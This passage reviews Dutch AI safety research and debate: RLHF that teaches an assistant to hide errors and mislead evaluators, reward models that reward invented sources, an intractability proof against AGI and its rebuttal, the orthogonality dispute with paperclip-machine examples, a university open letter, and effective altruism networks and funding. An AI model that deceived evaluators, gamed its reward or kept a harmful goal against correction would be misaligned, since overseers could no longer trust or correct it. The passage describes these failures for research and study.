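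Lang and his co-authors proved that these examples follow a general rule. Their proof assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation. If RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over an optimal one, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. A policy with a lower true value can therefore have a higher apparent value only if people overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

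The rule does not specify the size of the loss, which was only half a point in the CUDA example. The model also assumes that people calculate average values over every possible history of a computer, which nobody does. The researchers consider this assumption optimistic and expect real feedback to be at least as troublesome. There is some experimental support for this concern. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF could lead models to mislead evaluators who were short of time or expertise into overrating the models' performance on questions and programming tasks.

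A natural remedy is to tell the training program what the evaluator could see. In small simulations of the installation examples, this led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, though the paper attributes one of the three to luck. In the CUDA case above, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she thinks both are equally likely, her feedback fits a value of 10 for each, but it fits 0 for success without suppression and 20 for success with it just as well. A program that settles on the second pair of values will learn to suppress errors. More feedback of the same kind can't correct this, because both pairs predict the same choices.

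### Modelling what people believe

The remedy also requires a detailed account of the evaluator's beliefs, which is hard to get. Lang returned to this problem with Patrick Forré, also at Amsterdam, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). The paper studies how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Their starting point is a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video, and some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from that angle it seemed to be holding it. An ordinary RLHF program infers from this approval that people want the hand in front of the ball. If the program accounted for the evaluators' belief that the hand had grasped the ball, it could reward grasping instead.

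Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the ball is in the hand" or "the proof is correct", and no longer ask for a probability for every possible sequence of events. An evaluator believes each feature is present to some degree, multiplies that degree by how much she values the feature, and adds up the results.

A hypothetical example shows when this is enough to recover her values. A programmer values correct code at 5 points and clear comments at 1. If she believes every program she sees has both, she rates them all 6, and nobody can tell how much she values each. If she then gives a 1 to a program that she believes has clear comments but wrong code, that rating reveals the value of clear comments, and subtracting it from 6 gives the value of correct code. Lang and Forré prove that, in general, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the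 examples she sees cover, in combination, all the mixtures of features that can occur. Her beliefs about a particular example may be false, as long as the program learning her values has correct information about what she believes.

Nobody has a list of all the features a person uses, so they also prove that a richer set of features can replace the true one. This works if a linear formula can translate the richer set into the person's own features in a way that fits her beliefs. They suggest taking the richer set from a large AI model's internal representations. Interpretability researchers use similar linear translations to turn a model's activations into concepts that people understand.

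The proposal is preliminary, and Lang and Forré leave practical testing to future work. It also relies on one AI model to help interpret feedback about another. If the first model represents a situation wrongly, or lacks a feature that matters to the evaluator, the program may again reward the wrong thing.

### Small errors and large losses

Learned rewards can cause problems even with full information. Developers judge a reward model by its average error on examples similar to its training data, but then train a system to find whatever the model scores most highly. Lang also co-wrote *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, whose central theorem is that a small training error can coexist with large regret once a system optimises the reward, which researchers call an error-regret mismatch. Regret is the difference in true value between the best available behaviour and the behaviour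 the system ends up with.

Suppose a chatbot gives ordinary answers 999 times out of 1,000 and cites an invented source once. Ordinary answers deserve 8 points and the invented source deserves 0. The reward model scores every ordinary answer correctly but wrongly gives the invented source 10. Its average error is only 0.01 points (10 divided by 1,000). But a chatbot that maximises this reward will invent a source every time, and its true average score will fall from almost 8 to 0.

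In general, if a behaviour makes up a share d of the training data, an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/d on that behaviour. The argument assumes that the error is averaged over a fixed set of data, that the system can produce the rare behaviour at any time, and that training pushes it towards the highest predicted reward. If the data cover every possible behaviour, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. When each behaviour has a share of at least d, the regret cannot exceed 2ε/d. In this example, an average error of 0.0001 would limit the regret to 0.2 points. However, a system that writes long texts has so many possible behaviours that most have a share close to zero, which makes the guarantee very weak.

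Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. Under the standard form of this penalty, optimisation multiplies the odds of the invented source by e^(2/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, because the invented source's predicted score is 2 points higher. The optimised chatbot invents a source in less than 1 per cent of its answers when λ is 1, and in about 96 per cent when λ is 0.2. A strong penalty therefore keeps invented sources rare here, but it also limits how much the chatbot can improve, and a developer who trusts the low average error has no obvious reason to choose one.

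More data could fix this fault, unlike the problem of the hidden error messages, provided that someone thought to include enough invented sources and the evaluators recognised them as invented.

### People, motives and money

Over eight years, ten Amsterdam-affiliated researchers wrote or co-wrote the work described here on probing, editing, circuits and evaluators' beliefs. Most were studying language. Hupkes and her co-authors wanted to understand how networks handle nested structure, and De Cao and his co-authors wanted a way to fix mistakes with little computation. The greater-than study is harder to classify because it came out of a safety organisation's programme but was about how a language model does mathematics. Only Lang and Forré explicitly studied how to control advanced AI.

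Much of the work on *When Your AIs Deceive You* came from outside the University of Amsterdam. Scott Emmons and Davis Foote, both at Berkeley, conceived the project, and Foote proved the theorem on deceptive inflation and overjustification. Lang proposed an important change of direction, proved the results on what can and cannot be learned from feedback, and wrote most of the long mathematical appendix.

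The two projects also differed in their funding. De Cao and his co-authors, whose research happened to be useful for safety, had money from the software company SAP, the European Research Council, the EU's Horizon 2020 programme and the Dutch research council, NWO. Lang, who did his research for the sake of safety, thanked Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, for financial support, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence for hosting him during part of the project.

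## Dutch academic arguments against AGI claims

Ronald de Haan, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, and Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in Nijmegen, helped write a proof that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. If they are right, campaigners on existential risk fear something that will probably not exist for decades. Van Rooij and Guest have since led a protest against AI products in universities and the claims companies make for them. Two philosophers in Eindhoven accept that superintelligent AI may come but think the usual argument for its danger is invalid.

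### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so a program that thinks like a person could exist in principle. But an engineer would still have to find it. They imagine Dr Ingenia, an engineer with error-free data who can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. If she can't succeed, they reason, real engineers with messier data can't either.

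Dr Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. A situation is n bits long. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

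The left side is the probability that program A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the score of a program that picks behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat that score. Her method may fail most of the time, as long as it finds such a program with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

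This standard is very low. If situations are 100 bits long and people might show two of eight possible behaviours in each, a random program is human-like 25 per cent of the time. With ε and δ both set to 1/n, Dr Ingenia needs a program that is human-like 26 per cent of the time, and her method may fail in 99 out of 100 attempts.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and claim that it is intractable. A method is tractable if its running time grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A method whose running time doubles with every extra bit is intractable, because at 100 bits it takes 2^100 steps, a number with 31 digits.

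### The reduction

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which in 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard. Nearly all computer scientists believe no fast method can solve an NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives examples, each a string x of n bits with a label y of 0 or 1. She is promised that one of two cases holds and only has to decide which. Either an efficient program of size at most k predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size is right more than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)) of the time, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c at one half and strings of 10,000 bits, the extra term is 1/2^100, so in the second case the best program is practically no better than a coin toss.

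Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve this problem:

1. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give its examples to Dr Ingenia's method, as if each x were a situation and each y were what a person did in it.
2. Let the method produce a program, and count how often that program is right on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
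4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that there is none.

Suppose again that the method succeeds once in 100 attempts and then beats chance by one percentage point. If a perfect program exists, 500 attempts have a more than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one program that is right 51 per cent of the time. If no program beats chance, no number of attempts will produce one that does. Dr Ingenia could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since nobody can do that, she cannot have a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

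### What is supposed to follow for AGI

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". By this account, companies cannot have solved the learning problem in the months or years they take to build a system, so their systems must go wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look.

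They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because people can use these in an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because quickly building and joining all the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole.

Guest and van Rooij are mainly concerned about their own discipline. They object to psychologists who treat language models as models of the mind, or even as substitutes for human participants in experiments. Their argument, in a Radboud University news item, includes a comparison with tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone understood what causes the tides.

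Van Rooij and her co-authors also intend the proof to refute companies that call AGI inevitable. They say a company would need a method that provably finds a human-like program in a realistic time to justify that word. This is a reasonable demand of anyone who claims certainty, but it has less force against campaigners on existential risk, who can be right to worry even if AGI is only fairly likely.

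### Guerzhoy's objection

The weak point is the step in which Dr Ingenia's method receives the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, because those examples need not have anything to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and her co-authors introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples.

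This matters because some distributions are far harder to learn than others. The labels could come from a cryptographic hash function, a formula that scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly recover the input from the output. A method that fails on such labels may still learn how people answer a greeting. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, and the proof rules out only a method that works on every distribution. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no fast method can learn every efficient program from examples.

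Guerzhoy, who works at the University of Toronto, shows that the proof is flawed because it would also rule out tasks that computers can do. The mathematics doesn't depend on people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs, and prove that no computer can learn to classify them. Computers learned to do so in 2012. The same method would even prove that no computer can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is trivially easy.

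The argument from ideal conditions fails for the same reason. Van Rooij and colleagues gave Dr Ingenia perfect data, which makes her task easier than a real engineer's, but they also required her method to cope with data that no human would produce, which makes it harder. The difficulty of her task therefore does not show that a real engineer's is at least as hard.

Van Rooij can answer part of this, because she and her co-authors do not allow D to be completely arbitrary. A computer must be able to sample from it quickly, and Guerzhoy reports that she considers this restriction important. He replies that it excludes too little, since a computer can quickly produce endless strings of gibberish that no person would write.

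Guerzhoy doubts that finding something unlearnable within human behaviour would instead repair the proof. With pen and paper, people can carry out very complicated procedures, perhaps including the ones that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. But if the training data include what people wrote down along the way, the procedure becomes easier to learn, and removing those notes makes the problem artificial. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but that doesn't prevent anyone from building an AI system that does a tax lawyer's job. People may also mostly follow procedures for which somebody has already written a program, and an AI system could learn from the program.

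A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to cover learning methods with helpful built-in assumptions, such as the networks that first did well on ImageNet, which had a structure suited to natural images. A structure suited to human behaviour may or may not exist.

In a later article about traps for psychologists who use AI, Van Rooij and Guest still tell readers to realise that "AI systems cannot scale". Repeating the conclusion does not fix the gap in the proof, and Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. However, he does not claim that AGI is feasible, and he agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. The theorem barely changes what we know about whether or when AGI will arrive.

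Even a sound version of the argument would leave room for dangerous AI, because AI-by-Learning is about imitating people, whereas an AGI only has to do their work as well as they do. Chess programs beat every grandmaster partly by playing moves that no grandmaster would choose. A system that planned cyberattacks very differently from people would fail Dr Ingenia's test and still be dangerous.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

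Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, leave the feasibility of AGI alone and examine what is supposed to follow from it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, both then at Eindhoven University of Technology, reconstruct the usual argument as follows:

- Premise 1: AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
- Premise 2: An agent can have any goal, however intelligent it is.
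- Conclusion: Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012. It implies that a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. In the standard example, such a machine turns everything on Earth, including people, into paperclips.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goal one is given. This change of meaning would make the argument invalid.

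The obvious way to repair the argument is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, Müller and Cannon find premise 2 doubtful. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask herself whether this was worth doing and decide to stop. People reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals, so a machine that far exceeds them in every intellectual respect should be able to do this too. Müller and Cannon refer here to Fischer and Ravizza's work on responsibility, which the Delft philosophers used for their account of meaningful human control.

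Müller and Cannon doubt premise 1 if intelligence means instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is not dangerous because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to discover that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon call this stepping outside the frame of a problem, and they regard it as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep deciding which battles matter and may give one up to win the war.

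Müller and Cannon argue that an AI system that can think like the general should also be able to ask whether its own goal is a good one. They illustrate this with 14 thoughts that an improved AlphaGo might have. Believers in existential risk assume that it could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

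### Whether the argument survives with one meaning

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A program whose goal is to win at Go has a reason to think about its electricity supply, because it needs electricity to win. It could also think about whether winning matters, but nothing about its goal would make it act on the answer.

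Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so the machine keeps its goal, even though it has reflected on it as Müller and Cannon say an intelligent being should.

Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine could threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts ecosystem protection as its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The paperclip machine would then rewrite its goal because this would result in more paperclips. Häggström had already examined such cases with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). They distinguish a strong thesis, that almost any goal is compatible with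 any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, that almost any combination of goal and intelligence level is possible in some environment. The argument for existential risk does not need the strong thesis, as long as dangerous goals can persist in the environment we live in.

Häggström also answers the list of thoughts. The Go program is clever enough to consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but if "utility" means games won, the statement is false and the program will reject it. Some other thoughts on the list would be useful to a ruthless machine. For example, a machine that understood that world domination might cause suffering and violate people's rights could predict who would resist it. It would know the same facts as a decent person but not regard them as a reason to stop.

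Müller and Cannon can answer this reply only if three claims are true: some moral truths are objective, any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and anyone who discovers them is moved to act on them. In that case, a superintelligent paperclip machine would give up making paperclips. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each claim, and he is sceptical that all three are true but does not rule it out. That possibility therefore lowers the risk but does not remove it.

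Even if a superintelligent machine acted on the correct morality, that might not save anyone. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that the correct morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on this could convert all available matter, including human brains, into something that produces more pleasure per kilogram than brains do.

Müller and Cannon expected some of their opponents to reply that no goal is better than any other. They complained that nobody who relies on this assumption states or defends it, and that it would make discussing whether extinction is bad pointless. Häggström considers this reply a straw man. He doubts that there are objective moral truths, yet says he argues about ethics almost every day. His case requires only that a good moral argument may fail to sway a machine, much as it can fail to sway a heroin addict.

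A machine could be very good at thinking about new means to a goal without doubting the goal itself. The argument for existential risk therefore still holds if "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and Müller and Cannon themselves quote a definition of this kind.

The argument depends on machines having stable final goals. Häggström admits that part of his defence is circular, because he assumes such goals are possible to show that a machine would keep them. A system whose tendencies are inconsistent after training, as people's are, might change in ways that neither side describes. Premise 2 is also only a claim that a dangerous goal is possible. How likely it is depends on how developers train their systems, so work such as Lang's on faulty human feedback is more useful for judging the size of the risk than any definition of intelligence.

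*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes the orthogonality thesis and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, because intelligence evolved to help organisms survive and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Evolved intelligence does come with values, but a tiger's values do not protect deer, and AI developers do not have to repeat the evolution of animals. The argument makes arbitrary goals less natural, but it does not show that they are impossible or that the likely goals are safe.

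Müller and Cannon are more cautious than their conclusion suggests. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly, and they say the question is worth investigating because they may have made a mistake. Cannon also posted the argument as *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI risk. He invited readers to find errors that he and Müller, his supervisor, had missed.

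### The open letter against AI in universities

The charge of hype does not depend on the intractability theorem, because a company can exaggerate what its products do whether or not AGI is possible. Critics argue, roughly, that companies make money when people believe their products think, or soon will, but that the products cannot do what the companies claim. In the critics' view, public institutions believe the claims anyway, buy the products and neglect their own work, so they should refuse the products instead of adapting to them.

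Guest, van Rooij and 29 other academics applied this reasoning to higher education in an open letter of 27 June 2025, *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025). They addressed it to the boards of all Dutch universities and universities of applied sciences, and made five demands:

- Resist the introduction of AI into the universities' own software.
- Ban students from using AI for assignments, as universities already do with essay mills, which sell ready-made essays.
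- Stop treating AI hype and the industry's false claims as normal.
- Strengthen the academic freedom of staff to enforce these principles in their teaching, their research and the computer systems they have to use.
- Support critical thinking about AI, free from the conflicts of interest that come with industry funding.

They also want universities to reconsider any direct financial relationship with AI companies, mostly for educational reasons. They write that a university should teach students to deal with unsolved problems, and that students who hand their thinking to a chatbot do not learn this. They add that even a chatbot's true answers are true by accident, because the model has no concern for truth.

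By July 2026 the letter had 2,078 signatures, 1,919 of them verified. The signatories include students, lawyers, a school teacher and people living in Belgium and Portugal, so the total is not a count of Dutch academics. That month Guest wrote that Radboud's executive board had not replied in a year.

In September 2025, just over two months after the letter, Guest and 17 co-authors set out their case at greater length in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (Guest, Suarez et al., 2025). They compare AI to tobacco, combustion engines and social media, which they describe as products that people accepted uncritically or had imposed on them. The WRR also compared AI to the combustion engine, but as an example of a technology that society gradually learned to use. Guest and her co-authors regard the engine as a mistake that scientists should have done more to prevent.

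In the abstract of the published version, Guest and colleagues add that phrases such as "generative AI" hinder scholarly discussion. Universiteit Leiden's *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (2026), which announces a seminar on the paper, gives an example of imposition in which software companies use updates to add chatbots to programs that universities already use, without giving staff or students a say.

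### Replies from colleagues

*Allow the adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), a counter-letter, appeared two weeks after the letter. It supports careful thought about how AI fits with good teaching and scientific integrity, but rejects the claim that AI prevents people from remaining independent and transparent. On this view, a researcher who uses a chatbot can still check its output and report how she used it.

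Egon Willighagen, who works on chemical data and open science, took a position in between. He went through the demands in a blog post, *AI Technologies in Academia* (Willighagen, 2025). He could not accept the ban on AI for assignments as written, because it matters when and how students use it, and because he thinks European law expects researchers to use AI. But he fully agreed with the spirit of the demand. The discussion at Maastricht University had pleasantly surprised him, because it started from the position that AI should not be used without a reason.

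Willighagen's distinction points to a tension in the letter. Its title opposes uncritical adoption, but a ban on AI for all assignments would also prevent critical use. A university could ban students from using chatbots to write history essays, since they would miss the practice the essay is supposed to give them. It could still ask computer science students to find the errors in a chatbot's program, which would exercise the scepticism that Guest and van Rooij want to encourage.

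People who understand AI are on both sides of the dispute. The letter's original signatories include Felienne Hermans, a professor of computer science education; Djoerd Hiemstra, a professor of computer science; and Mark Dingemanse, who leads a research section on AI and language technology.

The charge of hype is stronger as advice to universities than as an argument against AGI. A company's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but the claims may still be true. The comparison with tobacco also holds only partly. Tobacco companies made money by denying that their product was dangerous, whereas critics of AI hype often complain that warnings about superhuman machines are a form of advertising. That may describe some companies' motives, but it poorly describes those of PauseAI, which wants the companies to stop developing their most advanced systems.

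### Progress by 2026

AI systems have become much better at mathematics and programming since van Rooij and her co-authors published their theorem in 2024. This progress counts against a prediction they drew from the theorem, that performance cannot scale up to problems of real-world complexity. They applied the prediction to problem-solving and reasoning, which programming requires, and programming is more open-ended than a board game. Test results cannot refute the theorem itself, however, or supply the missing link between it and human behaviour.

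They could correctly reply that solving harder problems does not make a system more human-like. But they also wrote that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough, which makes it hard to know what evidence would change their minds. The bar they set was only slightly better than chance, and even old language models continue a sentence as a person might far more often than randomly chosen words would. If the theorem did apply to human language, no company should be able to train such a model in a few months.

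For Müller and Cannon, it matters more that AI systems have become less specialised. A chatbot can write out all 14 thoughts on their list, including those about honour and promises, so a machine can clearly represent such thoughts, but this does not show that they guide what it does. AI assistants that search the web, write programs and operate other software during a single task also have a much wider frame than AlphaGo's board, which makes it more plausible that a goal-directed system could look beyond its original problem. High scores in mathematics do not show whether a more intelligent system would give up a harmful goal. To find out, researchers would have to observe what systems do when an assigned goal conflicts with a moral reason.

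The signatories of the open letter called AI models useless to universities and said the technologies lack their advertised capacities. The word "useless" becomes harder to defend as the systems improve, and each advertised capacity needs checking again as the products change. Better systems do not weaken the objections about consent, dependence on companies and industry funding. They may strengthen the worry about learning, because a chatbot that writes better makes it easier for a student to hand in a good essay without being able to write one.

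## Effective altruism and rationalist networks in the Netherlands

LessWrong, where Michael Cannon invited people to find errors in his argument, is the main forum of the rationalist community. Rationalists try to reason more accurately, and the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was warning about superhuman AI before it opened in 2009. Effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good, came to AI from charity. At first, many of them compared ways of helping the world's poor. The effective altruist Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. He later ran Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to AI Safety Initiative Groningen's *About us*, Karnofsky turned to speculative technologies because he thought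 the stakes were so high, and Open Philanthropy will support work that is more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the expected value is high enough. By this reasoning, a grant with one chance in 1,000 of saving a million lives is worth as much as one that is certain to save 1,000, and a grant that slightly reduces the risk of extinction could be worth far more than either.

### Effective Altruism Netherlands

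The movement's national organisation, Effective Altruism Netherlands, hired two full-time community builders in February 2022. The country had one city group and one university group in 2021. By the end of 2022 it had three city groups and 13 university groups, according to *Updates from the Dutch EA community*, and the number of people finishing an introductory course had risen from 45 a year to about 400. More than 650 people attended a conference in Rotterdam in 2022.

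The community has not kept growing at that rate. In their annual review, *EA Netherlands*, Herbert and mariekedev (2026) estimate that about 250 people finished an introductory course in 2025. A conference in Amsterdam that December drew 517 people, more than the 380 in 2024 but fewer than in Rotterdam. Herbert and mariekedev, who ran the organisation together, count about 750 active members and 16 local groups. They also run a shared office in Amsterdam with eight desks.

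In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, 5.8 per cent of respondents lived in the Netherlands, the fourth-largest share after the United States (34.4 per cent), the United Kingdom (13.5) and Germany (7.0). Relative to population, the Netherlands had about 1.6 times as many respondents as the United Kingdom, three times as many as the United States and nearly four times as many as Germany.

Elsey and Moss distrust rankings of this kind because one or two extra respondents can greatly change a small country's position. This is less of a problem for the Netherlands, which had at least 100 respondents, but keen local organisers may still have persuaded an unusually large share of members to take part. OscarD (2024), in *Number of EAs per capita by country*, made a similar calculation from the 2022 survey and found that Northern and Western Europe had rates comparable to those of English-speaking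 countries, while Estonia had by far the highest rate. On a separate measure, people in the Netherlands made 4.8 pledges per million inhabitants in 2025 to give away part of their income, compared with 3.9 in the United Kingdom, 1.7 in the United States and 1.6 in Germany.

The Netherlands seems to have an unusually large share of the effective altruism movement, which is very small. Early results of a survey commissioned by Effective Altruism Netherlands suggest that only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of the population really know what effective altruism is. About a third of the respondents to the 2024 survey who lived in the Netherlands had come from another country.

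AI is only one of the community's interests. Doneer Effectief, a Dutch donation platform for charities it considers effective, raised €8 million in 2025. Dutch respondents were slightly less inclined than British ones to prioritise existential risks over global health and poverty.

### AI safety student groups

Students at several universities have set up separate AI safety groups, often with help from the local effective altruism group. *AI safety university groups* argues that a reading group on AI attracts many students who would not join a general effective altruism group. The main activity is usually a course called AI Safety Fundamentals. In a five-week version in Delft, students read for two hours a week, then discussed the material for an hour and a half in groups of four to seven. The subjects included AGI, systems that learn the wrong goal, and interpretability.

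HenningB and Herbert (2023), in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, collected these figures from the organisers:

| City | Finished the course | Attended hackathons |
|---|---|---|
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |

The Utrecht group grew out of the student effective altruism group there. One of its alumni launched the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which describes itself as a central point for connecting researchers and organisers across Europe. In Delft, the master's student Jan Wehner and others ran the Delft AI Safety Initiative, which the university newspaper, Delta, profiled in *Humans of TU Delft*. Jelle Donders founded effective altruism and AI safety groups in Eindhoven and Tilburg, and spent a gap year on community building with a grant from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 he led an online event with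 OpenAI researchers that drew more than 1,500 people at four universities.

AI Safety Amsterdam is affiliated with the University of Amsterdam and is the group most closely connected to the kind of research done there. A few of its master's students study interpretability under Leonard Bereska. The group also supervises theses and holds a weekly lunch.

Groningen has the founding chapter of Safe AI Netherlands, a national organisation that also has chapters in Utrecht and Amsterdam. Its director, Alexander Müller, says it has run its course at least nine times and taught more than 100 students. The organisation has also worked with the municipality of Westerkwartier on rules for the use of AI.

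### Remmelt Ellen and AI Safety Camp

Remmelt Ellen co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands but no longer considers himself part of the movement. On his forum profile, he blames the "overreaches" of the community and its philosophy. He also helped launch AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams work on AI safety projects, and has coordinated it with Linda Linsefors. In March 2026 he was raising money for its twelfth edition.

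Ellen wants to stop companies from building AGI because he thinks nobody can control it well enough to keep it safe. Most technical safety researchers, by contrast, hope to make advanced AI controllable. Ellen coordinates the camp's projects on pausing or stopping AI. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI* he calls for an alliance with workers, consumer organisations and environmentalists who object to AI for their own reasons.

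Ellen's views are controversial among effective altruists. His October 2024 post explaining why activists were barricading OpenAI had a score of minus 13 on the movement's forum, where readers vote posts up or down. Another forum user argued that the camp had become worse under his influence. One of the camp's organisers replied that Ellen had not accepted any project that they would have rejected.

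### Ties to the campaigns

Ellen went from founding an effective altruism organisation to opposing AI development, but he left the movement in doing so. The best-documented personal tie is between the two campaign organisations, the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, the Observatory's founder, Otto Barten, is secretary of Stichting PauseAI, the foundation behind PauseAI. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, chairs the board, and Michiel van den Ingh is treasurer.

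The Observatory also drew contacts and an audience from the effective altruism community. In its first year it organised drinks and introduced journalists to effective altruists and others interested in the risk from AGI. It advertised its 2023 debate in Amsterdam in effective altruism WhatsApp groups, where one member later wrote that it was "surreal to see politicians take AIS [AI safety] seriously". It also advertised on its own social media and through the venue, and a newsletter mentioned the event, so effective altruists may not have filled most of the 320 seats.

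Later in 2023, representatives of both campaigns began meeting the student groups and ENAIS in a national forum. Before that, contact had been sporadic. The participants agreed to try to organise a joint event for at least 200 people by mid-2024, but at the second meeting it became clear that nobody had time to work on the forum's plans. HenningB and Herbert expected the forum to continue as a place to exchange information.

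PauseAI still uses the community's facilities. Its Dutch members met at Effective Altruism Netherlands' office to plan their work for 2026, and they also invited effective altruists to the meeting. According to PauseAI's *2026 Kickstart*, 11 people had signed up.

The campaigners and the effective altruists knew and helped each other, but these ties do not show that Effective Altruism Netherlands set up or directed either campaign.

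### Who paid

The Observatory's founders paid for its first year themselves. In 2022 it received its first outside grant, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps donors choose organisations that work on humanity's long-term survival. The fund started in 2019 with about $2 million, originally from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. The Observatory could do a lot with small sums because its staff did most of the work. The 2023 debate cost less than €2,000, most of it for the venue, but took two senior team members about four weeks of full-time work.

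PauseAI had been active for almost a year when Stichting PauseAI was established on 13 February 2024. The foundation has had charitable status since that day, so Dutch donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. It raises money through donations, grants and merchandise, and does not pay its board members. Its first financial year ran until the end of 2025. Ellen, one of PauseAI's smaller donors, gave $50 towards payments for volunteers and wrote that he trusted Meindertsma.

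In a June 2026 fundraising appeal, PauseAI put its total budget since 2023 at less than $600,000, for work in more than 15 countries. It had a reason to stress how little it had spent, and the figure does not show who gave the money. PauseAI said its funds would run out in October 2026 and that it needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to carry out its plans and $3.5 million to expand faster.

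Community building in the Netherlands has had steadier support. Effective Altruism Netherlands spent about €197,000 on its operations in its latest grant period, about as much as PauseAI had in an average year for all its countries. Most of the money came from programmes of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an international organisation that supports local groups. The Centre also paid about €181,000 for the 2025 conference in Amsterdam.

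Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has supported the student groups. The Groningen group published the terms of its grant, which required only a report of at least two paragraphs on how it had used the money. It also listed Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Moskovitz has invested in the company. The group concluded that the grant did not compromise its independence. That may be true of the grant's conditions, but a funder can also shape a field by choosing whom to support. The group wrote that Open Philanthropy was inclined to fund it because it gave priority to catastrophic risks.

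The funders' influence extends beyond the student groups. Of the 24 users of the shared office in Amsterdam who answered a survey in September 2025, 17 had received money from funders connected to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
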